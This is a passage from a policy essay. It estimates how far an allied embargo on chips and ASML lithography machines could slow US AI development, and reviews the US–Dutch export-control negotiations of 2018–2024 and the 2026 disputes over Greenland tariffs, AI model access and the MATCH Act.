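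These figures are for the whole world, but the United States has most of the world's AI chips, so 2.6 is a reasonable value for American growth too.

| Domestic share of additions (*d*) | Stock after a one-year embargo | Percentage of the normal 2.6 | Time this growth normally takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.08 | 42% | 4 weeks |
| 10% | 1.16 | 45% | 8 weeks |
| 30% | 1.48 | 57% | 5 months |
| 50% | 1.80 | 69% | 7 months |

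American companies' compute shortfall would grow over time. If domestic production supplied 10 percent of their chips, they would have 81 percent of their normal compute after three months, 66 percent after six months and 45 percent after a year. After two years they would have 23 percent, assuming that domestic production grew as fast as normal demand. Such growth would be much less likely if deliveries of chipmaking machines stopped, so the Netherlands would have good reason to join a long embargo even though it could contribute little to a short one.

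The loss would be larger for companies that mainly run AI agents for customers. Li finds that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, because newer chips improved at it by more than their raw speed suggests. If capacity grew at that rate and the domestic share were 10 percent, these companies would end the year with about 30 percent of the capacity they would otherwise have had.

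The model does not include stockpiles. A reserve equal to three months of normal deliveries would be 0.4 units, which would raise the total after a year from 1.16 to 1.56. But to build this reserve, companies would have to leave scarce chips in a warehouse, where they would soon become outdated. In the leading AI supercomputers, performance per chip grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

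It also ignores chips that fail or that companies retire. These losses have a limited effect, since Epoch AI points out that chips from the last two years would make up a large majority of the stock even if no chip ever wore out. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, chips more than two years old provide only about 15 percent of it. During an embargo, companies would also keep old chips that they would normally replace.

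One other omitted factor would weaken a cutoff, and another would strengthen it. American companies could rent computing power abroad or buy accelerators through other countries, so the allies would have to watch where their chips went. But American plants also need Japanese wafers and photoresist and Dutch servicing. If the allies withheld those too, domestic production could fall well below its normal share.

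### Misuse with chips already installed

An embargo would be a poor response to misuse that had already begun. An agency that used AI to track political opponents could take more chips from commercial customers. If the government raised the agency's share of American compute from 1 percent to 10 percent, the agency would have ten times as much without importing anything. The embargo would at least make this harder, because customers who lost their chips could not replace them and would have more reason to object.

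A cutoff would also do less to stop a group that moved quickly. If the group tried to seize power over three months, it would still have all the compute it started with, and the allies would have denied it only the growth in compute it might have expected.

A cutoff would only gradually slow even a reckless race to train ever larger models, which needs new chips. Companies could keep their largest training runs going by using chips that now serve customers.

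### Better algorithms on the same chips

Companies also make AI more capable by improving the algorithms that train it, which they could go on doing during an embargo. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much this contributes. They combined 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks to rate 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then related these ratings to the amount of calculation used in training:

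*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

Here *C* is a model's capability, *F* is the number of calculations used to train it, *k* measures how much extra calculation raises capability, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. In the central estimate, *k* is 0.168, and *b* rises by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The number of calculations needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of *e* to the power 0.297/0.168, or about 6.

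The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Without any growth in the computation used for training, they would still have improved by about 0.3 units a year. So if an embargo stopped training runs from growing, AI might still improve at a little over half its usual pace.

That fraction is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate *k* from only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, and the estimates differed widely. The yearly saving in computation could be anywhere from nothing to 50-fold. Progress with frozen training runs could be anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths of the normal pace.

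In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Kaplan reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than a tenth of the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty.

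An embargo imposed today could not prevent American companies from training a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations, because they already have far more chips than they need to do it. Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, could perform up to 2 × 10²⁰ calculations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, it would complete the training in about two weeks.

Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. One method is reinforcement learning, in which they reward the model for completing tasks well. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's article.

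But researchers need chips to find better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. If an embargo left researchers with 45 percent of their normal compute after a year and research labour stayed the same, software progress would be about 30 percent slower. The slowdown could be greater because AI agents, which also run on chips, now do some of the research. Companies could reduce the slowdown by moving chips from customers to researchers, but they would lose sales.

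Together, these estimates suggest that an embargo would noticeably slow AI development within a year but not stop it. They also suggest that the supply of chips for research matters more than for any single training run.

### What an embargo would cost the allies

The suppliers would start losing revenue at once. The largest American technology companies plan to spend $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, of which about $540 billion is probably for computing equipment. An embargo that stopped 90 percent of these equipment purchases would block about $480 billion a year in sales. Much of this money would have gone to Nvidia and other American designers. If foreign suppliers normally received a quarter of the $480 billion, which is only an assumption, they would lose about $120 billion a year, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea.

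TSMC could not make up the loss by selling the same accelerators elsewhere, because American companies own the designs and American export rules would cover the chips. It could make other chips in its plants, but Apple and AMD, which also need its most advanced processes, are American too. Memory makers have more freedom, since they could convert some production lines to ordinary memory.

ASML's losses would depend on how far the dispute spread. If ASML cut off only American plants, other customers would probably buy the machines. If Washington responded by blocking exports of the light sources from San Diego, ASML would lose those sales too. Dylan describes halting EUV deliveries as "mutually assured destruction at best" and adds that Washington could extend the dispute to finance or security.

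European customers could not replace the sales ASML would lose. Casteels reports that Europe accounted for less than 1 percent of ASML's 2025 revenue of more than €32 billion. In September 2026, ASML said it had sold "absolutely nothing" there that year (Shilov, 2026, *ASML says it sold 'absolutely nothing' in Europe in 2026*). A collapse in ASML's sales would also hurt other European companies, because it spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

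The wider economy would suffer as well. Many foreign companies and public services use AI that runs in American data centres, so a shortage there would raise prices or reduce access in the allied countries too. If the US government rationed compute, it could give American customers priority.

The United States would also suffer immediate losses. Nvidia would lose most of its American sales within weeks, long before American AI developers fell far behind their plans, and its managers and shareholders would press Washington to settle. But the suppliers' workers and shareholders would press the allied governments to settle too. American data centres would keep earning money from their existing chips, which might let Washington wait longer than the allies.

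Allied suppliers would lose much less if allies withheld only part of their supplies, and allies could increase the cut later. But if they cut deliveries by a quarter and American suppliers still provided 10 percent of the compute normally added, American compute would grow 2.24-fold in a year instead of 2.6-fold. A government determined to misuse AI would then have little reason to give in.

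## The US–Dutch negotiations over ASML's exports, 2018 to 2024

No allied government has cut off the United States from chips or chipmaking machines. In the closest case, the United States pressed the Netherlands to keep ASML's machines out of China. Between 2018 and 2024, the Dutch government restricted three groups of machines, each time after American pressure. ASML was already the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so if controlling a chokepoint gives a small country influence over the United States, these negotiations should show it.

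### How ASML came to depend on American technology

Philips and ASM International founded ASML in 1984 with help from the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, and government subsidies paid for about half of its early research. Much of the early work on EUV took place in the United States with money from the Department of Energy. According to Dylan, that work passed to the Dutch after Congress cut the funding in 1996 and Intel stepped in with a research consortium called EUV-LLC. ASML and the German optics company Zeiss set up a European consortium two years later, and the two groups merged in 1999.

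Intel supported the merger because it wanted more companies to be able to build EUV machines. Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, already belonged to the consortium. Tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out, so the consortium welcomed ASML, which received a licence to manufacture the machines. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, including its EUV licence, and Intel ended up with only one supplier, a foreign company. In 2013 ASML also bought Cymer, the San Diego company that makes its light sources.

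ASML still does a lot of its work in the United States. Its largest research site outside Europe is Silicon Valley Group's former campus in Wilton, Connecticut. Another subsidiary, HMI in San Jose, develops the electron-beam tools that find defects too small for other instruments. ASML's machines also contain chips that American companies designed with American software. ASML makes EUV machines under its licence from the Department of Energy, but American patents last 20 years from filing, so those from the 1990s have expired. The San Diego factory probably gives Washington more power over ASML today than the licence does.

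### The EUV licence for China

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to export EUV machines to China. American officials began lobbying against it the same year, according to *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* (van der Lugt, 2024). Defence officials from both countries met at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. The licence expired on 30 June 2019, before ASML had delivered any machines, and the government did not renew it.

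ASML applied again, and the government neither approved nor formally refused. *Small state influence in high stakes games* (Van Veen, 2024), a master's thesis at Leiden University, cites October 2020 advice from the Dutch defence ministry. The ministry warned that two EUV machines would help China build an independent chip industry and better weapons, including missiles with more accurate navigation. It also mentioned an urgent appeal from the United States, which it called the country's most important security partner. Part of the Dutch government therefore had its own reasons to refuse, although some of its information came from Washington.

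Van der Lugt told the Dutch news site IO+ that the understanding over EUV left ASML free to sell its older DUV machines to China (*ASML, The Netherlands or the EU*). If Washington accepted that bargain, it lasted about four years.

### American companies first

DUV machines did not need an export licence at the time. In 2014 the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on export controls for goods with military uses, had taken DUV lithography off its control list because EUV was about to overtake it. But Chinese companies found ways to make advanced chips with DUV machines, helped by American etching and deposition machines.

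On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment to China to stop Chinese companies from making processors of the 16-nanometre generation or better and comparable memory chips. According to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, the United States did not wait for its allies because Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could, and because it wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear burdens it refused to bear itself.

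Restricting exports alone was risky for the United States. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. With that help, the controls would have barely slowed China, and American companies would still have lost their Chinese customers. Washington therefore needed the Netherlands and Japan to keep their companies from helping China replace the American machines, and it also wanted them to restrict exports of their own lithography machines.

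In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that Washington could not simply impose changes, "because the Americans need us too". Mark Rutte, then prime minister, denied in January 2023 that he felt under pressure. Later that month President Biden raised the issue with Rutte at the White House, and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached an unpublished deal with the Dutch and Japanese governments.

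Van der Lugt writes that the United States brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations, but cites no source for this. Van Veen found that Dutch ministers often stressed how much the Netherlands relied on American military strength, especially after Russia's invasion, so the United States may not have needed to make an explicit threat.

### What the overlay thresholds measure

The Dutch government announced its new controls to parliament in March 2023 and published them on 30 June. It used a ministerial order, since EU law lets a member state restrict additional exports on grounds of public security. Changing the Wassenaar list would have required the consent of every member, including Russia. The Dutch legal texts did not mention China.

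The government had to decide which DUV machines to restrict. These machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which is too long to print the smallest features in one exposure. Chipmakers can split the pattern for a single layer across several exposures, each adding lines between those already printed, but the machine must align every exposure very precisely. The regulations use a measure of this alignment error called "dedicated chuck overlay", after the chuck that holds the wafer. It is how far out of line a new pattern is when the machine prints it over one it printed earlier.

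| ASML machines | Overlay | Restricted first by | Dutch licence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV models | Not used; the rules go by wavelength | Netherlands | Already before 2018; none granted for China since 2019 |
| NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i | 1.50 nanometres or less | Netherlands | From 1 September 2023 |
| NXT:1970i and 1980i | More than 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres | United States, from 17 November 2023 | From 7 September 2024 |

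The Dutch export threshold of 1.50 nanometres covered only ASML's most advanced DUV machines. Rutte defended such narrow controls by distinguishing chips for refrigerators from chips for military use. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) said investors should expect no material effect on the company's finances.

### Washington extends the restrictions

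In October 2023, less than two months after the Dutch controls took effect, the United States restricted the next group of machines itself. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, set the de minimis threshold at zero for lithography machines with an overlay of more than 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres, if the buyer would use them to develop or make advanced chips. Under the rule, a single controlled American component was enough to bring such a Dutch machine under American law.

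Van der Lugt calls these older machines ASML's cash cows and says Washington had overruled the Dutch government. The immediate effect was smaller than this suggests. After discussions with American officials, ASML said in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the rule covered only a limited number of advanced plants.

The rule also exempted exports from any country that had put the same machines on its own control list. The Dutch government could therefore recover its authority over the 1970i and 1980i by adopting the restriction Washington wanted, and it did so in September 2024. Members of parliament had asked what the American rule meant for Dutch sovereignty, and ASML had struggled to satisfy two licensing systems (Verdict). The new trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she was acting "for our safety", as quoted in XM's *Dutch government retakes export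 control over two ASML tools from US*. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) described the change as technical.

The Netherlands gained some control, because its own officials would now decide on each licence application. But the United States had decided which machines needed a licence, and it could presumably restore its own rule if the Dutch approved too many sales.

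Washington used the same method in the last major round of negotiations. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration was considering using the Foreign Direct Product Rule to stop allied companies from servicing machines in advanced Chinese plants. By the end of the month the administration planned to exempt several allies, including the Netherlands, according to *Reuters* (van Gerven, 2024), a short item on the trade site Bits&Chips.

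The final rule came out on 2 December. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's guide, explains that a foreign machine could now fall under American controls if it contained even one chip made with American equipment. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip. But companies exporting from a listed country, or from one with equivalent controls, did not need an American licence for many of these sales.

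Euronews (2024) reported that ASML was exempt. Japan and the Netherlands were expected to announce their own related controls in exchange for such exemptions, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). The MATCH Act, a 2026 bill, would give allies 150 days to align their controls with America's or face the Foreign Direct Product Rule (The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine*).

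### Signs of Dutch influence

The Dutch controls took effect seven months after the January 2023 deal, although Washington was in a hurry. Some of the delay was ordinary lawmaking. ASML said when news of the deal emerged that legislation would take time (Fortune (2023)). Dylan reports that the two governments had agreed on the whole timetable in advance, and so does not count the delay as evidence of leverage. But Washington's agreement to the delay could itself have been a concession to the Dutch.

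The American decision to restrict American companies first is better evidence of allied influence. Alan Estevez, who ran US export controls, said publicly that allies had kept asking the United States to have "skin in the game", and called the October 2022 controls a down payment. Former officials told Dylan the same thing. Dylan objects that Washington would not have imposed the controls unless it expected them to hurt Chinese chip production. That is probably true, but Washington could have had both reasons. The Dutch may have influenced when American companies lost sales, and which ones, even if they did not change the overall policy.

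Van der Lugt adds that the United States restricted etching machines only after Dutch companies complained. The 2023 rule partly supports this, because it added dry-etching machines to the 2022 list, which consisted mainly of deposition machines. But the 2022 controls already blocked nearly all American equipment from Chinese plants known to be making advanced chips, so American etching companies already faced some restrictions.

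ASML also continued to ship restricted machines after the Dutch controls took effect. In September 2023 the Dutch government issued licences that allowed deliveries through January 2024, and ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's total sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, and its share of immersion DUV machines, the type under dispute, rose from 26 to 45 percent.

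These sales were valuable to ASML, but they do not show that the Dutch government changed American policy. Their volume surprised even the Dutch government. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, complained to ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded him the same month. By 1 January 2024 the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for the 2050i and 2100i machines. One American official recalled that Wennink blamed the Dutch government when the Americans criticised him.

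The episode also shows why a Dutch embargo against the United States could be hard to enforce. The Dutch government would need to know what ASML was shipping and be able to stop it. In this case, the government lost track of how much ASML was selling even though the two had worked closely together and had joined calls with American officials.

Van Veen finds that every Dutch policy change followed an American change or request. The Dutch used their technical knowledge to keep the 2023 controls narrow, but Washington widened them a few months later. The Dutch had a small, temporary influence, limited to the timing and details of the controls.

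### What former officials said

Dylan's essay, a preview of a longer paper, draws on interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials who took part in the negotiations. Dylan sorted their answers by whether they thought the Netherlands would have imposed the DUV controls on the same schedule without American pressure, and the answers supported the view that it would not have. Dylan also recorded every reason the officials gave for the United States not using the Foreign Direct Product Rule sooner, counting a reason if it came up at least once in an interview.

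The most common reason was the value of alliances. Biden had promised to repair them, and his officials preferred to persuade allies rather than coerce them. Some also worried that foreign companies would remove American parts from their products to escape the rule. None of the former American officials mentioned the risk of Dutch retaliation. One said the rule had been a "pistol on the table" throughout, and several regretted not acting faster.

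Dylan does not say how many people took part, so it is hard to know how much to infer from this silence. If 45 percent of the relevant American officials had worried about retaliation and Dylan had interviewed five of them at random, there would still be a 5 percent chance that none of the five had worried. With 20 interviews, the chance would be the same if only 14 percent of officials had worried.

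The officials were also speaking with hindsight, after seeing how many machines ASML sold to China in 2023. Loyalty to allies is also a more flattering explanation for restraint than fear of them. Still, former officials had little reason to hide a worry about Dutch retaliation if it had mattered much, because it would have helped explain why they moved so slowly. The finding is probably right about what the officials discussed at the time.

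The worry that companies will avoid American parts deserves more attention than Dylan gives it. Many companies raised it in their comments on the 2022 controls, and the bureau said it had revised its rules partly to reduce the incentive to avoid American products. If ASML moved the production of its light sources to Europe, Washington would lose much of its control over the company. That possibility restrained American officials at least a little, although the Dutch government had not threatened it. For a supplier country, gradually reducing the share of American parts in its machines may be a more believable threat than a sudden embargo. But the change would take years, and Washington could use its remaining control in the meantime.

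### Restricting sales to China and restraining Washington

In these negotiations, the United States wanted ASML to stop selling certain machines, and American export rules could block those sales directly. The same rules cannot force ASML to sell to American plants, so the Dutch would have a stronger position in a dispute over American misuse of AI than they had in 2023.

The Dutch also had only a moderate interest in resisting. They wanted to protect ASML's sales, but their defence ministry had its own worries about China, and their government grew more cautious about China over time. A government that feared for its country's independence would accept much larger losses, so the Netherlands' behaviour over DUV sales is weak evidence of how it would act under that threat.

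The Dutch government never threatened to withhold machines from American customers, so the case can't show how Washington would have responded to such a threat. It does show that hosting ASML was not enough to make American officials cautious. This suggests that allies could not count on deterring misuse without saying anything. To deter the United States, they would probably have to state in advance what they would withhold and why.

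The case also makes the Dutch position look stronger than it would be in a crisis. American officials held back mainly out of goodwill towards allies. A president who was using AI to seize power at home or to coerce foreign governments would be much less likely to feel that goodwill, and could use the tools that Biden's officials chose not to use against the Netherlands.

### Three conditions for leverage

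Dylan concludes that a middle power, a country that has economic or technical weight but does not lead in AI, has meaningful leverage only if it meets three conditions. It must control a chokepoint that the leading power cannot easily replace. A cutoff must harm the leading power more than the middle power. And the middle power must be able to withstand escalation for as long as the dispute lasts.

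The Netherlands meets the first condition with EUV machines. Canon has invested for years in nanoimprint, which stamps patterns onto wafers, but the stamps still wear out too quickly for the method to replace EUV in making the most advanced chips. The DUV machines at issue in the negotiations are a weaker chokepoint because Nikon also makes them.

The second condition depends on how Washington responds. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* puts the United States' share of ASML's 2025 revenue at roughly 16 percent and China's at 27 percent, while Bruegel puts China's at 33 percent. If ASML stopped selling to American customers, it would directly lose at most 16 percent of its revenue. If Washington then blocked its sales to China, the total would rise to 43 percent, using the CSIS figures. A halt in shipments from San Diego would also put its remaining EUV sales at risk.

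The same loss would also hurt the Netherlands far more than the United States. In 2020 the American economy was about 23 times as large as the Dutch one, so a loss of $20 billion would have been about 2.2 percent of Dutch output but only about 0.1 percent of American output. The embargo would have to do much more damage in the United States before the American government felt the same pressure to settle. Slowing the whole AI industry might do that much damage.

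### Escalation into finance, cloud services and defence

Dylan distinguishes vertical escalation, which stays within the chip industry, from horizontal escalation, which spreads to other fields. Blocking the light sources would be vertical. The Netherlands would find horizontal escalation harder to withstand, because it has nothing like ASML in other fields.

The US Treasury could bar ASML, or the officials who ordered the embargo, from transactions in dollars. Banks outside the United States would probably comply to protect their access to the dollar, as European companies did when they left Iran in 2018. ASML would then have trouble paying suppliers and receiving money from customers, including those in Taiwan and South Korea that the embargo did not target.

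Washington could also order American cloud companies to stop serving Dutch ministries or businesses. The companies could cut off service much faster than the Dutch could switch to other providers. But the American companies would lose business, and every other foreign government would have a reason to leave them, so Washington might hold the order in reserve.

The Netherlands is most exposed to American pressure in defence. In 2020 the United States spent about 59 times as much on its armed forces as the Netherlands. The United States could delay spare parts, share less intelligence or cast doubt on its promise to defend Europe. Doubt alone would be frightening while Russia was at war with Ukraine. In *The Limits of Leverage*, an essay on European chokepoints, guywj concludes that the Netherlands is "outgunned" once finance, cloud services and American military protection are counted. Dylan's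 interviewees agreed that the Dutch were unlikely to win a cycle of retaliation.

The Dutch are also at a disadvantage because Washington could disrupt payments within days, while a halt in EUV deliveries might take more than a year to hurt American AI companies. The Dutch would be in a stronger position if Taiwan or South Korea withheld chips or memory at the same time.

Support from the rest of Europe would make the retaliation easier to bear. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, are more optimistic than Dylan and say ASML gives Europe "great leverage" over chip supply. But they argue the EU will keep relying mostly on national measures because its constitutional powers are divided.

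During the DUV negotiations the Dutch tried to win European support and largely failed. Van der Lugt says the largest member states cared more about American subsidies that threatened their car industries, and hoped to use ASML as leverage to protect those industries. Van Veen thinks ASML's uniqueness made the Dutch more isolated. No other member state had a company like it to defend, so none had much reason to share the risk of angering Washington or Beijing.

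## Europe's disputes with Washington in 2026

In 2026 European governments had three new reasons to want leverage over the United States. In January President Trump threatened tariffs to obtain Greenland, and in June his administration cut foreign users off from Anthropic's most advanced AI models. Since April, Congress has been considering the MATCH Act, a bill that would extend American limits on chipmaking exports to ASML's business in China. Trump threatened allies more openly than Biden's officials, who had mostly tried to persuade them. Even so, European governments do not appear to have threatened to withhold ASML's machines from American customers in any of these disputes.

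### The tariff threat over Greenland

Trump wanted the United States to own Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. On 17 January he announced a 10 percent tariff on goods from eight European countries that had sent soldiers to the island. The tariff would start on 1 February, rise to 25 percent in June and last until Denmark agreed to sell. One of the eight countries was the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

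The EU's quickest possible response was tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, which it had prepared during a trade dispute in 2025 and then suspended until early February 2026. The European Parliament also stopped work on approving the trade agreement that had ended that dispute. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted to go further and use the Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU law that allows joint countermeasures in many fields besides tariffs. Germany, which exports more to the United States, was more cautious. Some commentators suggested holding back ASML's machines, but no government publicly took up the idea.

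Trump dropped the tariffs on 21 January, four days after announcing them. He said he and NATO's secretary general, the former Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte, had agreed on the framework of a deal. American share prices had fallen by about 2 percent the day before. Nobody outside the White House can say how much the European threats, the markets and Rutte's diplomacy each contributed to his decision. The threats probably helped by frightening investors, who would have worried less about a trade war if Europe had seemed ready to give in.

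Halting ASML's deliveries would have been a poor response to this dispute, because it might have taken a year or more to reduce the supply of chips to American companies. European tariffs would have hurt American exporters at once. The dispute also ended before European governments had to choose their next step, so it provides little evidence of whether they would ever use ASML as leverage.

### How the Anti-Coercion Instrument works

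The EU adopted the Anti-Coercion Instrument in 2023, two years after China blocked Lithuanian goods to punish Lithuania for hosting a Taiwanese office. The law defines coercion as using or threatening measures that affect trade or investment in order to get the EU or a member state to make, change or drop a particular decision. Trump's tariff threat closely matched this definition.

The European Commission first examines the case, normally for no more than four months. National ministers then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether it counts as coercion. They need a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The Commission then negotiates with the other country. If the talks fail, the Commission proposes countermeasures, and national officials vote on them in a committee, again by qualified majority. The options include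 tariffs, limits on imports and exports, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on services, investment and intellectual property.

No single EU country can veto a decision, but thirteen together can block one, and so can four if they have more than 35 percent of the EU's population. Germany and Italy together have about 32 percent, so they would need only two medium-sized partners to block one.

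Because the options include export limits, the other member states could in principle vote to limit exports of ASML's machines even if the Netherlands objected. Dutch officials would have to enforce the decision, and they might do so half-heartedly. The Dutch could also find the law useful, because a joint decision would make it harder for Washington to punish the Netherlands alone.

If each step of the procedure takes its full time, the EU needs about six months to establish that coercion has taken place, before it starts to negotiate. Trump had given the eight countries 15 days. In January the EU had never used the law, so it could influence him only through the prospect of later countermeasures.

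### The June order on AI access

In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models for users outside the United States. According to Casteels, Europeans went without these models for nearly three weeks, until Washington lifted the restrictions after negotiating with the company. The order came days after the European Commission proposed a second Chips Act and other measures to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

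Allies could have made an unusually clear demand in this dispute, that Washington restore access. They could also have found partners, because the order applied to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as well as Europe. Taiwan or South Korea could have cut American supplies of new accelerators within weeks. But Casteels mentions only the negotiations with Anthropic, and no threat from a foreign government. Anthropic had its own reason to press for a settlement, because the order was keeping its best products out of every foreign market.

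The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in Washington that month to lobby for ASML and could have linked the export restrictions on the company with access to AI models. *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) reports his complaints about the MATCH Act but no mention of access to AI models.

The Anti-Coercion Instrument would have been of little use. It applies when a country is trying to change a European decision, and Washington does not seem to have asked Europe for anything in return for access. The order also ended long before the Commission could have finished its examination.

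Three weeks is a short time for governments to organise a response, so their restraint does not show what they would do about a permanent cut-off. The case does show that Washington can cut off users almost immediately by ordering one company to withdraw a model. The Dutch government could also act with a single order, to ASML, but the effect would be slower because American AI companies would keep the chips they already have.

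### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in the House and the Senate on 2 April to close a gap in the existing controls. American toolmakers may not service equipment in Chinese plants that produce advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Huawei's AI chips come from plants that use such machines.

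The original text of the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would give American officials 60 days to list the machines and Chinese plants they want to restrict. Allied countries that make such machines would have 150 days from the start of that period to adopt equivalent controls. If a country did not, the US government would have to impose its own controls on that country's exports and servicing.

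The bill's controls would cover every immersion DUV machine, regardless of its overlay. The Dutch government used overlay thresholds in 2023 to keep its restrictions narrow, and the bill would make those thresholds irrelevant to sales in China.

The controls would also cover any machine with any controlled American content. Replacing its American parts would not exempt ASML, because the bill, like the American rule of December 2024, also covers machines containing chips that were probably designed or made with American technology. Washington could also act indirectly by restricting what ASML does with American components that are already controlled, such as the light sources from San Diego.

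The bill exempts existing plants in China owned by companies from outside China and other "countries of concern", including those of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. South Korea and Taiwan would therefore have less reason than the Netherlands and Japan to oppose the bill, although they could hurt American AI companies fastest.

The MATCH Act would let American officials lift the controls once an ally adopted its own, but would require them to restore the controls if the ally later weakened its rules. The Commerce Department treated the Netherlands in much the same way in 2023 and 2024, and the act would make that practice mandatory.

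The bill's sponsors have softened it since April. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026) reported, citing Reuters, that within weeks lawmakers were narrowing the bill but keeping its countrywide limit on immersion DUV machines. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June by the bill's House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, would add a milder version to the annual defence bill.

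| | Original bill, April | House amendment, June |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Sales of restricted machines to China | Officials refuse licences | Officials normally refuse licences |
| Servicing in restricted Chinese plants | Officials refuse licences | Companies need a licence |
| Choice of machines | All immersion DUV machines, and others that officials add | Officials choose after a review |

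Under the Senate version, the U.S. Congress would declare that a diplomatic agreement, helped by positive incentives, is the best way to align the controls. According to ChinaTalk, the difference from the House bill is one of tone.

By December, negotiators had combined elements of both versions in the table. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that allies would have a 150-day deadline, but that ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission. If Trump signed the bill in late December, the deadline would fall in late May 2027. That is tight, since the Dutch needed seven months in 2023 to turn a finished deal into working controls.

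Both the April and the June texts expire after five years, although ChinaTalk describes the controls as nearly permanent because no later president could undo them alone.

### The effect of a servicing ban

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent and its operating income by 16 to 17 percent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Based on ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, the lost revenue would be about €4.7 billion. The usual estimate of ASML's service revenue in China is only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so Dassen's figure probably includes lost sales of new machines that Chinese customers would not buy if nobody could maintain them.

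ASML is becoming less dependent on China. It expects to make about 20 percent of its sales there in 2026, down from 33 percent in 2025, partly because AI has increased demand elsewhere. In the third quarter of 2026 its sales reached a record €11.7 billion. Washington can therefore threaten a smaller share of the company's income than it could a year ago. But much of the new demand ultimately comes from American AI companies, so ASML would also lose more than before in an embargo against the United States.

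The debate over servicing Chinese chip plants is some of the best evidence of what would happen if the Netherlands stopped servicing American ones. IO+ expects Chinese plants to produce fewer working chips within 12 to 18 months of losing ASML's maintenance. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the machines to stop within a year, but it doubts this. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers locally, so Chinese chipmakers could hire them away with better pay. Parts would be a bigger problem, although Chinese suppliers might be able to provide substitutes for some of them, including the lasers in DUV machines.

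American plants would have the same option and easier access to parts, though their EUV machines are more complicated than the DUV machines in China. A servicing halt would more likely take many months than a few weeks to reduce American production substantially.

### Lutnick's claim about an EUV machine

In June, while the Dutch were lobbying against the bill, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick claimed that an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML denied this. NL Times reports that Lutnick accused ASML of circumventing the controls, while Casteels writes only that Washington believed a machine might have reached China. Neither report mentions any public evidence for the claim.

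The claim helped the bill's supporters whether or not it was true. The Dutch argued that they should keep making their own decisions because voluntary cooperation already worked, and a missing EUV machine would have been a serious failure of that cooperation. In late November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, still insisted that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage" (Euronews, *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe*, 2026).

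### The smuggling scandal that revived the bill

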